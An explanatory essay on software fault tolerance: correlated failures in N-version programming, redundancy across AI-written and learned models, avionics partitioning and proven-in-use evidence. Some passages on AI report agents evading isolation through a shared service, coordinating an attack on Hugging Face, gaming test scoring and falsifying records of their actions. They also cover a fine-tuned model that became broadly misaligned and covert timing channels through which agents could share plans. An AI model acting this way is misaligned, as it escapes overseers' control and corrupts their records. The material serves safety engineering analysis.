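Imagine that a very large number of programmers write a program for the same job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two of the programs at random. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaged over the inputs in actual use, a single program fails with probability E[θ], and

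P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so in practice two randomly chosen programs will do worse than the first term alone implies.

The earlier example of two complex protection systems shows how large the second term can be. Each system failed on a tenth of the hard demands, which made up 1% of the total, and never on the others. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms,

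E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³,

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴,

Var(θ) = 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶ = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵.

The variance accounts for 99% of the joint failures.

A majority vote among three programs like these fails on a hard input with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ over all inputs. Adding more versions lowers the failure probability, because most programs handle the hard inputs correctly. But if 60% of programs got the hard inputs wrong, a vote among three would get them wrong about 65% of the time, and a vote among more would be wrong more often.

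The model explains why independence fails, but engineers cannot use it to calculate how often the versions in a new system will fail together, because estimating θ would take many more versions than any project will pay for. Measuring joint failures directly soon becomes impossible too. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the coincident failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷, testers would need over 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing one coincident failure.

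### Making the versions differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population of programmers, working in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a company makes two teams use different methods, such as different programming languages and different kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and

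P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the pair will fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, on which its programs fail one time in ten. The result depends on how far the two sets overlap:

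| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 10⁻⁴ |
| Half | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1%, the overlap expected by chance | 10⁻⁶ |
| None | 0 |

Replacing half of the shared difficulties only halves the joint failures. The two methods must have almost no difficulties in common for their failures to be nearly independent.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, because engineers seldom know which inputs each method makes difficult. But they think two methods will always differ somewhat, so requiring two teams to use different methods should usually work better than only keeping them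 apart.

One condition is that the second method must be about as good as the first. A poor method may have different weaknesses and still fail often enough on the first method's hard inputs to make the pair worse.

### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus used two programs on different microprocessors to control the slats and flaps of the A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could land without it. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. These pairs only have to detect an error, so they are dangerous mainly when both programs make the same error.

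Airbus later used diverse software and processors for flight control, which an aircraft needs throughout the flight. It deliberately developed the A320's versions in different ways, and it also used diverse software on the A330 and A340. But the certification of these aircraft did not rely on the diversity, which was an extra reason for confidence in aircraft that depended on software more than any earlier airliner had.

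Boeing decided against independently written programs for the 777. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing instead compiled the same source code with different compilers for different processors. This protects against a fault in one processor or compiler, but a mistake in the source code affects every channel.

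The choice makes sense if Rushby is right that essentially all failures of flight software have come from bad requirements. Two teams that receive the same bad requirement will probably both implement it, even if their code is very different.

Service experience does not show which company was right. Littlewood and colleagues report that versions have disagreed in operation and that manufacturers found some software faults, none threatening. But a disagreement can also come from a brief hardware fault, which identical programs on separate computers would survive. As of 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse software. Single programs in aviation were also very reliable, so it is hard to say how much diversity helped.

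Littlewood and colleagues also describe cheaper forms of diversity than writing a second program. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. This let them survive 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state. Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail. The programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault, so retrying with a slightly different input can work as well as a second program or be almost useless.

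### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

Having AI coding agents write 27 versions of a program now costs far less than hiring 27 programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to agents from five systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. The agents used 23 models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python or Rust. The 48 programs that passed all 200 acceptance tests were then tested on a million random inputs.

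| In a million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of three versions with voting | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but voting cut the average number of failures about threefold for the agents, compared with 17-fold for the students. Ron and colleagues still regard the agents' result as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful.

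The average combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three versions, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single version. A set of three fails only on inputs where at least two of its versions fail, and there were only 429 inputs on which any two versions failed together. On average, the sets that failed did so on nearly all of these inputs, so many of the versions must have failed on almost the same inputs.

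Ron and colleagues found that a few kinds of bug caused most of the failures, and that these bugs appeared across agents and languages. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, however, had thought that none of the common faults they studied came from ambiguity in the specification.

A single specification may be unusual, so results from many problems are useful. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three ways of writing the prompt. It counts a program as reliable only if it passes every test for its problem, and it compares the gain from voting with the gain expected if failures were independent.

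Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which would have brought reliability to about 0.95. With three programs the share was 43%, and when all the programs came from the same model it fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues examined the faults by hand and found that even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying mistake.

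AI wrote these programs, but engineers can still inspect and test them like any others. The case is harder when the redundant channels are themselves learned policies.

### Whether learned models make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's argument also applies to learned models. θ(x) can stand for the share of all the models developers might have trained for a job that fail on input x. Some inputs, such as a pedestrian in heavy fog or a question with a tempting wrong answer, will be harder than others for almost any training method. The variance of θ(x) is then positive, so two separately trained models will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

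Models can also be similar for reasons that did not apply to the students. Different companies train on much of the same public text. They may also train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation, which can pass on the first model's mistakes along with its skills. Random differences between training runs do little to reduce the similarity from either source.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar different models' mistakes are. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

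| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Shared data, distillation, or an undisclosed common origin could explain this.

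More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Their figures for Helm imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, instead of 60%. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points.

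Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a different measure, which adjusts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. It also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, not just their final choice. In a preliminary analysis, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the trend stronger.

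Some of this similarity may come from the tests. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even independent models would choose the same one more often than if they picked at random. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will agree on the right one and be scored as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models more, because they make fewer real errors.

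The figures also do not show how often both models are wrong, which is the quantity in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Two better models may well fail together less often than two worse ones, because each fails less often. But the results suggest that as models improve, comparing their answers will reveal a smaller share of the cases in which both are wrong. On Helm, a system that refused to answer whenever two models disagreed would catch every case in which only one was wrong, but only about 40% of those in which both were.

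This matters whenever one model checks another. Kim and colleagues tried using one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. Each model used this way inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Knight and Leveson had warned about the same problem in the 1980s practice of testing two programs against each other and assuming that the output was correct whenever they agreed.

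### What real diversity would require

A common suggestion for driverless cars is to rely on different kinds of sensors. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single model with separate encoders for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each encoder turns raw sensor data into an internal representation, and the model combines these representations to interpret the scene. The paper compares the encoders to the independent channels that ISO 26262 accepts when designers split a safety requirement.

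Using both a camera and lidar could help if the camera fails or gets dirty. It would help much less against a mistake the model has learned, because both sensors' data pass through the same later stages. The separation is weaker still in the version Kirchner and colleagues describe, where software projects the lidar data onto the camera image and one vision network processes the result. They present a concept without test results and leave verifying the independence to future work.

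By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, a second channel helps most when it tends to fail on different inputs from the first. A radar measures the distance to an obstacle directly, without having to recognise it, so it may still detect an unfamiliar vehicle that a camera model misses. A second camera model trained on the same images will probably have trouble with the same vehicle, even if it has a different architecture. For language models, the easiest separate checks are those that do not rely on another model, such as running a program's tests or looking up a figure in a database.

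Engineers cannot assume that two independently trained models will fail independently. They have to test both on the same realistic inputs and count how often both fail. A second model can make a system safer, but engineers still need about 300,000 demands without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000, the same number as for a single model.

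Diversity may still be worth having. Littlewood and colleagues describe it as insurance against one version turning out unusually bad, and cite a system built to commercial standards in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. At that rate, adding a second version to a channel that fails on one demand in 1,000 would reduce failures to about one in 3,300.

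## Partitioning: shared aircraft computers and AI agents

Two channels can protect each other only if a failure in one cannot disturb the other. Aircraft designers used to get this separation with little extra work, because each function had its own computer. The autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system exchanged data but shared very little else, so a fault in one was unlikely to spread.

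The arrangement was expensive. According to Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a large airliner could have as many as 50 processors among its major functions, and a single faulty one could be enough to prevent take-off. Integrated modular avionics replaces many of these separate boxes with a few computers that each run several functions. Designers then have to restore the lost separation by partitioning, or enforcing boundaries that stop one program from disturbing another on the same computer.

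### Why sharing raises the level of every program

On a shared computer, a faulty program can overwrite another program's data, keep the processor so busy that others miss their deadlines, or send commands to another function's equipment. The other programs can do almost nothing about this, because they depend on the same machine.

The failure of a program at DO-178's Level D, the level for minor effects, could be catastrophic if it can make a Level A program fail. Without partitioning, every program on the computer therefore has to meet the level of the most critical one. Rushby points out that this can make aircraft less safe, because designers will leave out useful extras such as continuous self-tests if they have to develop them to Level A.

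Rushby advised against letting two Level A programs share a computer without partitioning, which some engineers thought was acceptable. It is much harder to show that a program never does anything unintended than to show that it does its own job. A program that briefly writes past the end of its memory area may keep working perfectly while it corrupts the other program's memory.

Partitioning does not help when the shared processor breaks, because every program on it then stops. Functions that back each other up may therefore need separate computers. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) gives the example of an air traffic control system and a flight management system, either of which could keep the pilots informed if the other failed. If both run on one computer, a single failure can disable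 both.

### Rushby's test

Rushby's "Gold Standard" for separation is that a partitioned system should contain faults just as well as an imaginary system would if every program had its own processor and devices, and every permitted message had its own wire.

This is a good mental benchmark, but nobody can run tests on an imaginary system. Rushby therefore gives an alternative version, which requires that the behaviour and performance of the software in one partition not depend on the software in any other. Developers can then test a program on the real computer with the other partitions empty, and it should run exactly the same way when the other programs are present, even if those programs are faulty.

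The alternative needs an exception for programs that are supposed to communicate. An autopilot has to respond to new data from the navigation system, so its behaviour depends on another partition. The exception has to allow these intended effects and exclude all others, and Rushby thought the wording needed more work.

### How the boundaries work

Memory is the simplest resource to divide. A memory management unit in the processor checks every address a program uses against a table of permitted areas. Only the kernel, the small core of the operating system, can change the table. If a program tries to write outside its area, the hardware blocks the attempt and hands control to the kernel.

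Ordinary desktop computers do this too, but they can still run out of memory when one program takes too much. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) sets the stricter requirement that one program's memory use must never cause another program's memory request to fail. A system can meet this requirement by giving each program a fixed area of memory in advance.

Devices need similar protection. Some can write to memory directly, bypassing the memory management unit, so a faulty instruction to a disk controller could overwrite another program's data. A device can also act on commands from the wrong program. According to Rushby, a software fault on the Clementine spacecraft sent garbage data over an unprotected connection, and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

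Time is harder to divide than memory. ARINC 653, an industry specification first published in 1997, defines the interface between aircraft programs and a partitioning operating system. The operating system runs the partitions in a fixed, repeating order set by a table that engineers prepare in advance. A timer ends each partition's time slot, even if the program has not finished.

A fixed schedule makes timing predictable but slows some responses. If a program runs for 20 milliseconds in every 100 and a pilot presses a button just after its slot ends, the program cannot respond for another 80 milliseconds. Letting the button interrupt whatever is running would be quicker, but it would take time from another partition. A faulty button that signals constantly could take a great deal. Rushby therefore recommends that the system hold back such signals, or that the program check for them during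 its own slot.

Programs in different partitions communicate through ports. The engineer who assembles the system decides in advance which ports to connect, and a program cannot open a new connection while running. Some ports keep only the latest value, which suits an altitude reading, and others queue messages so that none is lost. When partitions run in fixed time slots, a program should never stop and wait for an answer from another partition, because a fault there could make it wait forever.

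The operating system also monitors the partitions' health. When it detects a fault, it looks up the response in another table, which may specify ignoring the fault, restarting the program, restarting the partition or resetting the whole computer. This monitoring has to work even when the program is behaving strangely. On the Magellan spacecraft, a program got stuck in a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog timer, which was supposed to detect stuck programs.

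Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, quotes a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. The specification describes what an operating system's services should do, but developers still have to show that a particular computer enforces the boundaries between programs.

### The Boeing 777's shared cabinets

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, was the first airliner with integrated modular avionics. Two cabinets built by Honeywell do the processing for ten functions, including flight management, the main cockpit displays and thrust management. Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) reports that programs at Levels A, C and D can share processing hardware while their developers build and verify them independently. The cabinets' operating system was the forerunner of ARINC 653.

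Each cabinet contains several computer modules connected by a shared bus, so separating programs inside each processor was not enough. On many buses, modules compete to transmit, so a small delay in one program can change the order in which all the others get access. Hoyme and Driscoll (1993) explain in *SAFEbus* how they and their colleagues at Honeywell avoided this.

SAFEbus divides time into windows. When engineers design the system, they write a table that specifies which module may transmit in each window and where in memory the receivers will put the message. The messages contain no addresses, so a faulty program cannot send its data to the wrong place, and no program can change the table. Designers can let a backup module use a window if the main one does not transmit, but the window's length and the memory location stay the same.

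A broken module might still transmit at the wrong time and interfere with the others' messages. To prevent this, each module has two interface units, and each can block the other from transmitting when it is not the module's turn. The two units also send separate copies of every message, which the receivers compare bit by bit. Honeywell needed the chance of an undetected bus error to be below one in a billion per hour, the same figure regulators use for catastrophic failures.

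Hoyme and Driscoll argue that without this control over timing, certifying any one function would require considering every possible combination of events in all the functions, including every combination of failures. Suppose each of the ten functions had only five conditions worth testing, one normal and four faulty. Testing the functions separately would take 50 cases, while testing all the combinations would take 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million.

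The same problem would return whenever a function changed, so Honeywell also designed the bus to let engineers change one function without recertifying the others.

Boeing went further with its next airliner, the 787 (originally called the 7E7). According to FlightGlobal, the 787's Common Core System was a conceptual successor to the 777's cabinets and would replace dozens of standalone computers.

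### A Level A and a Level D program on one processor

Two of the 777's programs show how much work partitioning can save. The data conversion gateway, which passes signals between the aircraft's different data links, is Level A, and the central maintenance function, which can run on the same processor, is Level D. Suppose, with made-up sizes, that the gateway has 20,000 lines of code, the maintenance function 200,000 and the kernel 10,000.

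| What developers must verify | Without partitioning | With partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 20,000 lines | Level A, 66 objectives | Level A, 66 objectives |
| Maintenance program, 200,000 lines | Level A, 66 objectives | Level D, 28 objectives |
| Kernel, 10,000 lines | Level A, 66 objectives | Level A, 66 objectives, plus evidence that it keeps the programs apart |
| Effects of one program on the other | No harmful effect from any behaviour of the maintenance code | The kernel and hardware block every such effect |
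| A later change to the maintenance program | Level A again, including effects on the gateway | Level D again, plus a check that its memory, time and ports still suffice |

Partitioning cuts the Level A code from 230,000 lines to 30,000. Only those 30,000 lines need MC/DC tests, which DO-178 requires at Level A but not at lower levels. Developers must produce extra evidence about the kernel, but they can reuse much of it for every program they later add to the computer.

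In every 20 milliseconds, the gateway has a slot of 12, the maintenance program has 5, and the remaining 3 are for switching between them. If a fault makes the maintenance program loop forever, the kernel stops it after 5 milliseconds and the gateway starts on time. The gateway's developers only need to show that their program always finishes within 12 milliseconds, which they can do without knowing anything about the maintenance code.

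The boundaries do not make the maintenance program correct or check the messages it is allowed to send. If the gateway used the program's data, it would have to handle wrong values. Partitioning also relies on someone having graded each program correctly. Partitioning would not have stopped MCAS from moving the 737 MAX's stabilizer, because MCAS was supposed to move it.

### DO-297 and the annex to IEC 61508

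When each function had its own computer, one supplier could usually take responsibility for the whole function. On a shared computer, the function also depends on another company's processor, perhaps a third company's operating system, and a schedule that somebody else wrote. RTCA published DO-297, its guidance on integrated modular avionics, in November 2005 to deal with this.

DO-297 defines separate roles for the supplier of the computing platform, the suppliers of the programs, and the integrator who puts them together. Krodel and Romanski explain how these parties depend on each other through "commitments". For example, a program's supplier might commit to the program finishing within 12 milliseconds, and the platform's supplier to providing those 12 milliseconds in every cycle. The integrator writes the tables that turn these commitments into memory areas, time slots and connections,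 and must ensure that everything the programs share meets the highest level any of them requires.

Krodel and Romanski recommend doing this in stages. Engineers first assemble the platform, then test it with one program, and then add the others. If a program works alone but fails once the others are added, the engineers know to look for something the programs share.

They also found that suppliers have great difficulty predicting a program's longest possible running time on a sophisticated operating system. The whole schedule depends on this estimate. If it is too low, the kernel will work as designed and stop a program that has no fault.

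IEC 61508 takes a similar approach in other industries. Software that shares a computer with a safety function has to meet the same level as that function, unless the developers can show that the two are independent. The software part of the standard has an annex on "non-interference", meaning that one piece of software cannot make another on the same computer behave wrongly. The 2025 draft of the third edition divides this into independence in memory (spatial) and in time (temporal). It also covers the supporting software that enforces the separation and the programming practices that help maintain it. Like the scale of rigour for software techniques, this annex is guidance, not a requirement.

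### Processors with several cores

Partitioning is easier when a processor runs one program at a time. Rushby requires that during a program's fixed time slot, nothing may use the processor or memory except on that program's behalf. Even a single core does not quite guarantee this, because one program can leave its data in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor, and the next program then runs slowly until it has replaced that data with its own.

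A multicore processor breaks the condition all the time, because it runs several programs at once. The cores often share part of the cache and usually share the connection to main memory, so a program on one core can slow a program on another without touching its data. The memory management unit does not prevent this, because both programs use only addresses they are permitted to use.

In a made-up example, a program takes 5 milliseconds when it runs alone, with 3 spent calculating and 2 waiting for memory. If another core makes heavy use of the memory, each wait might take three times as long, and the program would need 3 + 6 = 9 milliseconds. The integrator has to reserve all 9, even if the worst case almost never happens. Two cores running such programs can together guarantee only 2 × 5/9, or about 1.1, times the work of one core running alone, so a safety case can count on very little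 extra work from the second core.

Engineers can reduce the problem by reserving part of the cache for each core, limiting how often each core may use the memory, or switching off all the cores but one. They can also measure a program's running time while making the other cores generate as much memory traffic as possible. But like any test, this can miss a worse combination that nobody tried. In their guidance on multicore processors, European and American aviation regulators now expect developers to identify how cores can interfere with each other and show that they have the interference under control.

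### No boundaries inside a network

Designers cannot partition a learned policy in the same way to protect its critical behaviours from its unimportant ones. In an ordinary program, the maintenance code and the gateway code occupy different parts of memory, and hardware can enforce the boundary between them. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many different behaviours, so no behaviour has a separate region that hardware could protect.

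ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the draft of technical report TR 5469, lists the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verifying AI.

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. When they asked the new model a set of selected questions on subjects other than code, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting the flawed code, such as a computer security class.

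The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate of how often it would appear in ordinary use. For partitioning, it matters more that the change spread at all. An engineer who edits the maintenance program can keep using the gateway's test results because the kernel guarantees that the gateway has not changed, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on one task has no such guarantee about any other task.

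Some large models are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of input through only a few of them. This saves computing power but does not enforce any separation between the experts. The model learns during training how to use them, all inputs still pass through other layers that the experts share, and nothing prevents a harmful behaviour from involving several experts.

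The aviation rule for unpartitioned software therefore applies to the whole network. If one model both drafts emails and controls a valve, all of its behaviour must meet the assurance level required for the valve. Designers can avoid this by training a separate model for the valve and running it in its own partition. They lose the convenience of one general model, but hardware can enforce the boundary between the two.

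### Separation around an agent

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running programs or browsing the web. The older methods carry over much better to agents. A kernel can limit an agent's memory, time and connections just as it can any other program's, because these limits don't depend on how a program came to behave the way it does.

Agents are harder to partition because, to be useful, they need channels that can carry many kinds of content. The 777's gateway exchanges known types of message at known times, and its designers could list every one. A coding agent may need to install software, read documents and run programs that nobody has seen before, so its designers can list the channels but not what will pass through them.

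In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws and meant to isolate them from one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

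The agents communicated through a shared service that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. As METR understands it, nobody had specifically designed the service to keep its users' activity separate.

This clearly fails Rushby's test. An isolated agent should behave the same way whether or not other agents are running, but METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The numbers are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools it considered often unreliable, and its data did not include all of the agents' activity.

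Rushby had warned about shared services in 1999. If partitions share a file system, for example, he regards the software that manages it as an extension of the kernel, and its developers have to show that it keeps the partitions separate. This gets harder as the software grows. By this reasoning, any service that OpenAI's agents shared was part of the boundary between them and needed the same assurance as the rest of that boundary.

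Monitoring also has to be outside the boundary. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. An aircraft's health monitor is part of the operating system, so a program confined to its partition cannot rewrite the monitor's records.

### Kernels designed for hostile programs

Rushby contrasts aircraft partitioning, which protects against faults, with computer security, which assumes that any program may be hostile. Suppose two programs take turns using the same scratch memory, and neither relies on what the other left there. This is acceptable on an aircraft, because a working program has no reason to read the leftovers, but in a security system it is a leak, because one program could leave a message for the other.

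In 1981, Rushby had proposed a design for the hostile case that is now known as a separation kernel. It is meant to make one computer look to each program like a separate machine, with only the connections that the designers have specified. Its developers have to show that an operation by one program doesn't change any unconnected program's view of the machine, and that the same is true of devices, since they can also carry information across a boundary.

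This is a better model for AI agents than ordinary aircraft partitioning. An agent can defeat a boundary designed only for faults without being malicious, by trying many ways to complete its task until one happens to cross the boundary. A faulty maintenance program may write to the wrong address, but it will not try another way if the hardware blocks the write.

Even a separation kernel may not remove every hidden channel. One program can signal to another by changing how quickly it uses a shared resource, much as one core slows another on a multicore processor. Security engineers often accept such a timing channel if they can limit it to less than about 10 bits per second, for example by adding random delays. Random delays would be unacceptable on an aircraft, where programs need predictable timing. For agents, even 10 bits per second may be too much, because a channel at that rate can carry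 108,000 characters a day, or roughly 18,000 English words. That is slow for stealing a large database but enough for agents to share a plan.

Channels that designers leave open on purpose are a more basic problem. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. The text of each message passes through the encryption unit, but the address must stay readable, so it goes around the unit through a bypass. A separation kernel can guarantee that there is no third route, but not that a hostile program will put only addresses into the bypass. The program could hide part of a secret message there.

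The designers of such a device can keep the bypass narrow and let through only addresses in a fixed format. An agent that installs software or writes code, however, needs a channel that accepts almost anything. The kernel can ensure that this channel leads only to an inspection program, but that program has to determine whether arbitrary code is safe, which is much harder than checking the format of an address.

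## Proven in use: past operation as evidence, and Ariane 5

Partitioning lets engineers keep a program's test results when they change another program on the same computer. Many engineers would also like to count a component's past operation elsewhere as evidence. A plant might have a pressure sensor that has worked for fifteen years, but its manufacturer wrote the software before IEC 61508 existed or kept few records of how it was developed. Nobody can go back and develop that software using the methods in the standard's tables. In a proven-in-use argument, engineers instead infer that the component is dependable because it has run long enough without dangerous failure.

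The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the users who find proven-in-use evidence attractive. Some need safety data for components they have already installed, some are replacing old equipment, and some are designing a new plant and cannot find an assessed device. Software engineers also often prefer to build on existing programs rather than start from scratch, as IEC (2016) notes in its specification on reusing software. In aviation, Daniels and Tudor describe strong lobbying to accept software that was not developed to any standard, provided it has enough service history. In 2021 RTCA and EUROCAE had a joint committee working on guidance for commercial and open-source software.

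### The routes in the standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives software three routes to a systematic capability. Developers can follow the standard from the start, show that the software is proven in use (Route 2S), or make up for missing records with later analysis and testing.

Proven in use replaces only the measures against systematic failures. Engineers still have to calculate the rate of random failures, meet the standard's limits on hardware design, and specify what the system does when it detects a fault, according to IEC guidance on the first edition (reproduced on a support page by Omron, a maker of automation equipment). The claim also covers only the functions that have a record. If a company has used a controller for years to regulate temperature, it cannot claim proven in use for an alarm output it never connected.

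DO-178 calls its version of proven in use "product service history". An applicant can ask for credit if the history shows that the software is as safe as the normal process would have made it. The regulator considers how well the supplier controlled versions and collected problem reports, how similar the old use was to the new one, how many errors appeared, and what has changed since. DO-178 does not set a required number of operating hours.

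ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, sets a numerical threshold for evidence from past operation. For ASIL D, its strictest level, the operating record must support a rate below one incident in a billion hours, where an incident is a failure reported to the manufacturer that could have made the car unsafe. The standard requires only 70% confidence, so 1.2 billion hours without an incident are enough. At 95% confidence, it would take three billion hours.

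### Failure-free hours at each level

Annex D in Part 7 of IEC 61508 gives non-binding guidance on how much operating history software needs. It uses the same rule as for testing, about 3/λ failure-free hours for 95% confidence. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its figures. The last column below assumes that each device runs all year.

| Level | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Devices needed to collect the 95% hours in a year |
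|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 |

These figures use the strict end of each level's range, so SIL 3 means at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, not 10⁻⁷. SIL 1 therefore needs three million hours here, although 300,000 would be enough to show the highest failure rate SIL 1 allows. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* offers a possible reason, which is that a component is only one part of a safety function and so should account for only about a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole.

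No laboratory could run a test of 300 million hours, but a widely used product can accumulate that many in service. Fifty thousand sensors running around the clock accumulate 438 million hours a year, which is enough for SIL 3 in about eight months and for SIL 4 in about seven years. A million cars driven 400 hours a year each would reach the ISO 26262 figure for ASIL D in three years. The method is attractive because, in principle, it can support claims of far lower failure rates than any test could.

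### What the record has to show

Hours of past operation count as evidence only under certain conditions, most of which are hard to check from a manufacturer's files. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out these conditions in more detail than Annex D did.

**The operating hours must come from the same software version.** The 61508 Association asks users for records of every firmware revision. If the 50,000 sensors are split equally among five versions, each version collects about 88 million hours a year, which is enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3. Daniels and Tudor say the hardware must be the same too.

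**The operational profile must be the same.** The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new profiles be identical, not just similar. In their example, a special combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it does not do its normal job. The supplier's records omit this mode because maintenance is not normal operation, and the customer may not know it exists. If the customer's plant produces that combination once in 500 demands, the software will fail on at least one demand in 500, which is too often for SIL 3, however long and clean the old record is.

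IEC's condition is looser. The old use must be the same as the new one or "sufficiently close", and if the two differ at all, engineers must show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are still unlikely enough.

Even the developers can be unaware of parts of the profile. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, developers had tried to keep their software from depending on GPS signals, and they assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with good GPS reception would not have revealed the dependence.

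**Someone must have noticed and reported every failure.** A plant may replace a faulty sensor without telling the manufacturer. If only one failure in ten is reported, the chance of seeing no reports in t hours is e^(−λt/10) instead of e^(−λt), so a clean record must be ten times as long to provide the same evidence, which for SIL 3 means three billion hours. If users never report one kind of failure, perhaps because another fault always hides it, even a longer record provides no evidence about that kind. The reports must also distinguish dangerous failures from safe ones, such as a needless shutdown.

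**The hours or demands must be known.** Sales figures are a poor substitute for operating hours, since some devices sit in a storeroom as spares. A protection system has to be judged on demands, the occasions when it is needed, rather than operating hours, and a plant may have one demand a year or none. Ten years of operation without an emergency can show that a shutdown system rarely acts by mistake, but not that it will act when needed.

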